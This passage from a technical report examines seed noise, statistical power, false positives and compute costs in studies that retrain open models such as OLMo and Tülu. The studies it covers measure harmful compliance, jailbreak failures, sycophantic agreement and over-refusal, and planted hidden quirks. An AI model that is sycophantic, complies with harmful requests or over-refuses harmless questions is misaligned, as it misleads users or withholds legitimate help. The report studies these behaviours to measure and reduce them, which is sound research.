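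They released the best run at each size and used the best 8B run as the baseline for their ablations, which makes every removal look slightly more damaging than it was. The full-mix model's score of 60.1 is 0.2 points above the mean of its five seeds, so the fair estimate of the overall loss from removing the safety data is 1.9 points instead of 2.1. The choice of seed could explain the 2.1-point rise in safety after removing WildChat, but the 18.4-point drop in the safety average after removing the safety data is far too large for that.

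Over-refusal seems especially sensitive to the random seed. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering ordinary political questions. They trained on three versions of the data, with two seeds for each, and compared the models after each of up to 12 passes through the data.

| Measure | Largest gap between the two seeds |
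|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 8.0 points |
| Over-refusal of harmless political questions that resemble harmful ones | 6.5 points |
| Refusal of harmful political requests | 4.1 points |
| Unsafe responses on three general tests | 2.3 points |

Each figure is the largest of 35 comparisons, so most gaps were smaller. On XSTest, a gap of 8 points equals 20 of the 250 safe prompts, and some of that difference comes from randomness in sampling the responses.

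These gaps help in judging the paper's own results. Adding harmless political questions to the training data cut over-refusal of similar questions from 32.9% to 4.2%, a drop more than four times as large as the biggest seed gap. Replacing compliant responses from an outside dataset with responses from Qwen3-8B itself cut XSTest over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, a drop only slightly larger than the biggest seed gap. This second result is more believable because the same replacement in another version of the data lowered over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%.

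### Which prompts fail and how often

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these seed studies, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, with a recipe close to the ones in this report. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They applied Tülu 3's SFT and then DPO on OLMo 2's preference data to each base model, with two post-training seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

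For every pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the two models failed to refuse each prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |

The post-training seed hardly affects which prompts a model is least likely to refuse. The pretraining seed has a much larger effect, and changing the pretraining data as well adds little to it.

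For the overall failure rate, by contrast, the pretraining data account for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19% (with a wide interval of 11% to 37%). Together with the high correlation, this suggests that a new post-training seed raises or lowers a model's failure rate on many prompts at once, so adding more prompts can't average out this noise.

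Most of the experiments covered so far are also limited because they don't vary the pretraining run. Xiao and Aranguri, for example, started every rerun from one SFT checkpoint of one base model. Repeating DPO with more seeds would show how reliable the result is for that checkpoint, but a model from another pretraining run on the same data might respond differently to the same edit.

A judge error that repeats on similar models could inflate these correlations, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses. The gap therefore appears with human labels too, but its size is uncertain because the check covered only four models.

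### A noise estimate for the OLMo 2 experiment

Xiao and Aranguri report one result per edit, but their random controls allow a rough estimate of the noise. The unedited DPO run had a harmful response rate of 7.63%. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. If random removal has no effect on average, these are four repeats of the same experiment. Their mean is 7.3% and their standard deviation is 0.72 points, so two runs would differ by about 1 point by chance.

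Sampling 12,000 responses accounts for only about a tenth of this variance. The published intervals for the two larger random removals, 7.69% to 8.67% and 6.22% to 7.12%, don't overlap, although neither edit had any obvious reason to change the model's behavior. A reader who relied on the intervals would see a clear difference between the two removals.

Treating the four runs as repeats is an assumption. The run without 30,000 pairs was about 8% shorter than the unedited one, and if that lowered its rate, the standard deviation of 0.72 points is too high. If all four runs shared a seed that canceled some of the noise, it is too low. Models with rates near 3% may also vary less than models with rates near 7%. With only four values, the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.7 points.

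Because the standard deviation of 0.72 is estimated from only four runs, two single runs have to differ by about 3.2 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the standard deviation were known to be 0.72, the threshold would be 2.0 points. When another run is compared with the average of the four, the threshold is 2.6 points.

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs gave a harmful compliance rate of 2.86%, which is 4.5 points below the four-run average and well beyond the variation expected between training runs. The differences between ranking methods are small enough that this variation could explain them. Among the five targeted rankings, the largest gap at the same number of removed pairs is 2.0 points for 3,000 pairs, 2.8 for 12,000 and 2.9 for 30,000. So the experiment gives good evidence that removing suspect pairs reduces harmful compliance, but it can't establish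 which ranking finds them best.

The odd rise for LESS between 12,000 and 30,000 removed pairs is 2.7 points, also below the threshold, so chance alone may explain it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

With $n$ runs per arm and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. That requires a true effect $\delta$ about 2.8 times as large as the standard deviation of the difference. Solving for $n$ gives

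$$
n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}
$$

If a behavior's standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, is 2.5 points, detecting an effect of 3 points takes 16 × 6.25/9, or about 11 runs per arm. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes 4. With so few runs, one or two extra per arm are advisable because the experimenter also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs.

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so comparing two good methods with each other is much harder than comparing either with doing nothing. In the OLMo 2 experiment, using the probe to remove 30,000 pairs beat using the toxicity ranking by 0.75 points. With a standard deviation of 0.72, confirming that difference would take about 15 runs of each method.

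Some published effects are large enough to detect with a single run. Blank and colleagues trained one student on each pair of teacher models. Reversing the Qwen3 teachers changed sycophantic agreement from 35% to 0.6%, which no plausible seed effect could explain. Their runs on random subsets of the data also suggest moderate noise, because sycophancy rose at every step as the subsets grew. But the 6-point difference between the two directions of the OLMo 2 pair is less certain, and this pair is the main evidence that the teachers' sycophancy matters apart from their size. If the noise were 2.5 points, confirming the difference would take about three runs in each direction, and probably one or two more.

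The table shows how many training runs some of the studies report for each setting.

| Study | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, SFT ablations | Five for the full 8B mix, with the best one kept; one reported for each ablation |
| Xiao and Aranguri | One reported per edit |
| Blank and colleagues | One student per teacher pair |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Two for three versions of the data, otherwise one |
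| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Five |
| Weckbecker and colleagues, subliminal learning | Ten |
| Paulo and colleagues, bad career advice | Twelve |

Cost probably explains why the studies with the most repeats used small models or small datasets, while those that edited the open preference data report single runs.

A compromise is to repeat only the comparisons that matter most. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested ways to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it on three tasks in a row. They tried several task orders and, for one of them, repeated the four central conditions with three seeds on both main models. On Mistral 7B, mixing in examples of safe responses left average compliance with harmful requests 51.1 points below the original model's rate. Training the model to match its original output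 probabilities on those examples left it only 5.4 points below. A single run would be enough to detect the first effect, but not the second.

Extra control runs are another efficient use of compute, because every edit is compared with the same controls. With one control run and one edited run, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41$\sigma$. Four control runs reduce this to 1.12$\sigma$ for every edit. Adding more controls cannot reduce it below $\sigma$, because each edit still has only one training run.

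### False finds from many comparisons

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviors, four rankings and two cutoffs, for 56 comparisons with random removal. If none of the edits had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, about three would still look significant, and the chance of at least one would be 94%. An experimenter who tests this many combinations and reports only the one that worked will therefore usually report an effect even if none exists.

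These comparisons are not fully independent, because several edits share a control. If the random-removal run happens to score high on a behavior, every filter for that behavior looks effective. In the OLMo 2 experiment, for example, removing 12,000 pairs with the probe appears to lower the harmful response rate by 4.9 points, while removing 30,000 appears to lower it by 3.8. The edited model had a lower harmful response rate at 30,000 pairs than at 12,000, but the control for 12,000 happened to have a higher rate than the control for 30,000.

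Picking the best of many results also exaggerates its effect. Xiao and Aranguri's five targeted rankings and three cutoffs gave 15 removal results, with a mean of 4.1%. Their standard deviation was 0.97 points, only slightly more than the 0.72 points among the four near-repeats. If all 15 edits were equally good, chance alone would put the lowest result about 1.25 points below the mean. The lowest result, the probe's 2.86%, was 1.2 points below it. The average reduction of 3.2 points is therefore a better estimate of what targeted removal achieves than the 63% reduction the paper reports for its best case.

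Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well each worked on a model. When they changed only the post-training seed, the same template ranked first on both models in only 67% of model pairs, even though the two models had nearly identical patterns of failure.

The simplest way to limit false positives from multiple comparisons is to choose one behavior, ranking and cutoff before training, and to treat everything else as exploration. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret the results, before each experiment. When a search is unavoidable, the experimenter can repeat the winning edit and its control with new seeds and estimate the effect from the new runs alone. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons also limits false positives, but with 56 comparisons the threshold falls to about 0.1%, which few real effects would meet with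 one or two runs per arm.

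## What reruns cost and how far small experiments carry

Training on each edit with several seeds would settle many doubtful comparisons, but every seed requires another training run. Finding suspect data costs little by comparison. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all 378,341 of OLMo 2's preference pairs at $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with an LLM judge. Testing a ranking then takes a full DPO run for every edit.

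The $30 pays for 12 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, at $2.50 an hour. Xiao and Aranguri also ran the ranking on a consumer graphics card in 36 hours for about $10. Neither figure includes the cost of building the probe, which required sampling 3.2 million responses to find its 150 prompts. The judge ranking cost $500 for about 757,000 scores. At that rate, building the probe would cost about $2,100 if a judge scored all 3.2 million responses.

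LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it has the same hidden cost. The toxicity ranking doesn't need them, so it may be the cheapest of the three for a first search for one behavior. The probe is better value for someone who already has it and wants to screen more data.

### GPU hours for one rerun

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the GPU hours for each stage of OLMo 3's final training runs. The table prices the Instruct models' stages at $2.50 per GPU hour.

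| Stage | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 167 hours, $420 | 647 hours, $1,600 |
| DPO | 225 hours, $560 | 775 hours, $1,900 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,777 hours, $9,400 | 5,706 hours, $14,300 |

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute because the model has to write responses before it can learn from them. In the 7B run, generating responses used 3,305 GPU hours, and updating the weights used 472. The stage takes even more compute for Think, whose responses include long written reasoning. For the 32B Think model, it took 95,900 GPU hours, or about $240,000, compared with 661 GPU hours for DPO.

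The SFT row leaves out the Think model's SFT, which a full rerun of Instruct would also have to repeat.

### The cost of a well-powered study

OLMo 2's preference data has about 46% more pairs than OLMo 3's. If the cost per pair is the same, one DPO run for the 7B model takes about 330 GPU hours, or $820. Xiao and Aranguri report 24 edited runs in their main comparison, 12 for two additional rankings and 4 with source models removed. By this estimate, the 40 runs cost about $33,000, nearly 40 times as much as the three rankings.

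The sycophancy study needed even more runs. Blank and colleagues list 31 retrained models in their results. They trained another 30 to test logit-linear selection, and an unstated number to test activation-based filtering. Most of the 31 listed models trained on half of the preference data or less, so at OLMo 3's cost per pair, training them all would cost roughly $10,000. Generating the new responses with nine teacher models would cost extra.

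A study can use more seeds without costing more if it tests fewer edits. Suppose an experimenter chooses one behavior and one ranking in advance, then compares an unedited recipe, targeted removal and random removal, with five seeds for each. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, this design can detect an effect of about 5 points. The table gives the estimated cost of these 15 runs for OLMo 3 Instruct.

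| Stages repeated | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $8,400 | $29,000 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning | $150,000 | $243,000 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | $156,000 | $267,000 |

On OLMo 2's larger dataset, the DPO-only version for a 7B model would cost about $12,000, a little over a third of the price of the 40 single runs. Xiao and Aranguri compared many edits once each, which is a sensible way to explore. The same money could instead have paid for enough runs of the most promising edit and its controls to measure the effect well.

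Rerunning DPO and reinforcement learning 15 times for the 32B Think model would take about 1.45 million GPU hours. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the original model from start to finish used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.38 million GPU hours. A properly repeated experiment on those last two stages would therefore need about as much compute as training the whole model.

These estimates also assume that the published settings still work after the edit. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that OLMo 3's four final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU hours, while developing that stage took 65,322, enough for about 134 average final runs. Some of that time went into trying different data. If the Allen Institute released the checkpoints and data from those trials, researchers could test the checkpoints for refusal and sycophancy without training anything. The trials weren't designed for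 this and may have changed several things at once, but researchers could at least use them to choose which edits to test in a controlled rerun.

### Stopping after DPO

The most common shortcut is to rerun one stage and test the resulting model without running the later stages. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, skipping reinforcement learning cuts the cost of retraining after an edit to the preference data by about 94%.

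Sycophantic agreement changes little during reinforcement learning in the published OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, but those checkpoints can't show whether the effect of one edit would last. The experiments by Xiao and Aranguri and by Blank and colleagues can't show this either, because they stop after DPO. This could be checked cheaply, for about $19,000, by taking one edited and one unedited 7B model through reinforcement learning. With one run each, the check could only confirm that a large effect survives, such as the one from swapping the Qwen3 teachers.

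### Training on a sample of the data

Training on less data reduces compute proportionally, but it can shrink the effect by even more. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on all 125,000 delta learning pairs raised the sycophancy rate by 25.6 points over the SFT checkpoint. Training on a random sample of 10,000 pairs (8% of the data) raised it by only 1.8 points (7% of the full effect).

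That trade is less fair than it sounds, because detecting small effects takes many more runs with different seeds. The table shows how much training each arm needs to distinguish each sample's effect from no effect, again with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| Pairs in the sample | Effect | Runs per arm | Total pairs trained on per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 31 | 310,000 |
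| 20,000 | 5.4 points | 4 | 80,000 |
| 50,000 | 14.8 points | 1 | 50,000 |
| 125,000 | 25.6 points | 1 | 125,000 |

For this behavior, using a 40% sample saves compute, but using an 8% sample takes more than twice as much compute as using all the data. Small runs could be less noisy than assumed here, which would favor smaller samples. An experimenter could measure the noise by repeating the smallest run a few times before choosing a sample size.

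Harmful compliance may be just as hard to study in short runs. Xiao and Aranguri tested intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2's DPO stage on ten prompts and found that the behavior emerged gradually. A sample would also have to include enough of the pairs that cause the behavior. A random tenth of the dataset would contain only about 300 of the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and nobody has shown that 300 are enough.

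### LoRA instead of full training

LoRA lets a rerun fit on fewer GPUs, but there is little evidence on whether it preserves the effect of an edit. Blank and colleagues trained 24 students on 25,000 preference pairs with LoRA and two with OLMo 3's own settings, which update every weight. Both students trained with OLMo 3's settings were more sycophantic than any of the LoRA students.

LoRA may not be the reason the two setups differed, because the LoRA students also learned only from the first 20 tokens of each response, made eight passes over the data instead of one, and used different learning rates and batch sizes. The results also differed slightly on whether the selected pairs beat random ones, but the gap was small enough to be noise.

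Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments have a related problem, since their LoRA run on 1% of the SFT data produced a much less capable assistant than the published model. Xiao and Aranguri used a LoRA trained on a random 5% of OLMo 2's pairs to compute the LESS scores, so the ranking may reflect what that small run learned rather than what full training would learn. This could be one reason LESS did worse when many pairs were removed.

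A direct test would try the same few data edits with LoRA and with full training, keeping everything else constant. If LoRA gave smaller effects but ranked the edits in the same order, it would still be useful for screening edits.

### Tuning a finished model

Instead of rerunning the original training, many researchers fine-tune a finished assistant on examples of a behavior, which is much cheaper and works with any model whose weights are public. They call the results "model organisms" because they use them to study a problem under controlled conditions, as biologists use fruit flies.

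Models fine-tuned on narrow data may be unusually easy to study. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of such models with those of the originals. Amplifying the average difference often revealed what the models had learned from fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into the training set weakened the traces.

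In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether training inside the original recipe avoids this problem. They taught OLMo 2 1B three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they made one model by editing OLMo 2's preference data and repeating its DPO stage. They made six more by further tuning a finished model on three kinds of data, using each kind once alone and once mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. They repeated the comparison with a small Gemma model.

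The researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data so that nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirk in the models' activations with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle led to a correct identification 10.8% of the time for the models with edited preference data, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the trained models. These models' quirks were also among the hardest to detect with activation steering, though a third tool gave a different result for the Italian food quirk.

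Szablewski and colleagues tested three data orderings for the cake quirk, and the variation between them was much smaller than the differences above. Adding unrelated data didn't reliably close the gap. In eight comparisons with OLMo 2 models, the quirk became harder for the oracle to identify in two, became easier in two, and stayed about the same in four.

The researchers deliberately matched how often the behaviors appear, so these results don't show that further tuning distorts those rates. They do show that two models can behave alike while their activations differ. An attribution method that relies on activations could therefore look better on a model with a planted behavior than on one that picked up the same behavior during ordinary post-training. Xiao and Aranguri give this as a reason for studying a behavior that OLMo 2 acquired without anyone planting it.

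Szablewski and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to get hard test cases. They tuned a finished model with DPO, then trained a different model on the tuned model's outputs. The oracle identified the quirk in only 6.0% of attempts on these student models. The method is useful for testing detection tools, but because it starts from a finished model, it can't show what the original data did or whether a later training stage would have removed the behavior.

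### Smaller models

Most of the retraining experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some studies that mention larger models only tested the published versions, without retraining them on edited data.

| Study | Retrained with edited data | Tested without an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, SFT ablations | 8B | 70B, 405B |
| Xiao and Aranguri | 7B | 32B |
| Blank and colleagues | 7B, 8B | 14B and 32B teachers |
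| Rosser and Lee | 7B, with LoRA | – |
| Szablewski and colleagues | 1B | – |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 7B, 8B, 32B, 70B | – |

Bhalla and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of model size. Removing the 5% of pairs that most strongly favored compliance cut the harmful response rate by 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 56% in OLMo 3 7B, 64% in OLMo 3.1 32B and 75% in Tülu 3 70B. The edit helped the large models at least as much as the small ones. But the 70B model was trained on a different preference dataset from the other three, and each result depends on the researchers' choice of settings.

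Side effects may carry over less well. A developer who tried reward shaping only on OLMo 3 7B might have rejected it for causing over-refusal, a problem that OLMo 3.1 32B barely had.

The size of the original problem can also change with model size. Harmful compliance with distractors was about three times as common in OLMo 2 32B as in the 7B model, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't test whether removing the same pairs would reduce it there. Running the unedited recipe, targeted removal and random removal once each at 32B would cost about $8,500 in total, assuming OLMo 3's cost per pair. With a starting rate of 25%, one run of each could be enough to detect a large effect.

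The evidence about size is more systematic for pretraining data. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes on 25 datasets and checked whether results from the small models predicted which of two datasets was better for a model with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset in about 80% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to narrow down a list of candidates, though about one comparison in five is still wrong.

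The result is only loosely relevant to refusal and sycophancy because it concerns pretraining rather than preference data, its tests measure knowledge and skills, and its largest model is smaller than almost all of those in the table. Small models can also be too weak for a test to measure anything. Ettinger and colleagues note that on some tasks small models perform at chance level and differ by amounts that are hard to tell from noise, so the researchers group similar tasks and use substitute measures that respond earlier. Similarly, a model that can't follow a formatting instruction can't be used to test whether such instructions make it comply with harmful requests.

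### Other recipes and frontier models

A result is more likely to apply to frontier models (the most capable ones) if it holds across open recipes. Blank and colleagues found that training on OLMo 3's preference data raised sycophantic agreement by nearly the same amount in OLMo 3 7B (19.1 points) and Tülu 3 8B (17.2 points), despite their different base models and SFT data.

Xiao and Aranguri found a related safety problem in OLMo 3 7B using the method they had applied to OLMo 2. On a group of role-play prompts designed to draw out harmful content, the harmful response rate rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. The result shows that preference training can weaken refusals in a second recipe, but because they didn't edit the data and retrain, it doesn't show which preference pairs were responsible.

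There is also some evidence from a commercial model. Some of Gemini 3 Flash's habits depended on which teacher model wrote its SFT responses, so developers who train on other models' outputs have good reason to check which habits carry over.

Claims about particular data are the hardest to generalize. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after training on its preference pairs, while OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on its own. If two recipes from the same laboratory can have opposite effects, an outsider can't infer the effect of a closed dataset from either one. Frontier developers may also filter their preference data for safety more carefully than the Allen Institute did, and if so, few pairs that reward harmful compliance may be left to remove.

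Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because nearly all the retraining evidence concerns SFT and DPO data, which leaves the most compute-intensive stage largely untested. Frontier developers publish little about their post-training, but they probably rely on reinforcement learning more than the open recipes do. Even in OLMo 3, it took 17 times as many GPU hours as DPO for the 7B Instruct model and 145 times as many for the 32B Think model. Compute is a poor measure of influence on behavior, though, since much of the compute goes into generating responses to mathematics and coding problems.

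OLMo 3's jump on Yang and colleagues' opinion test suggests that the training stage can affect sycophancy. Repeating the 7B Instruct model's reinforcement learning once with the general chat prompts and once without them would cost about $19,000. If those prompts caused most of the jump, two runs would probably be enough to detect their effect.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle for frontier developers, who already have the data, the checkpoints and far more compute than these experiments need. They can test their own recipes directly, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. Outsiders could learn a lot from the results even if the training data stayed private.
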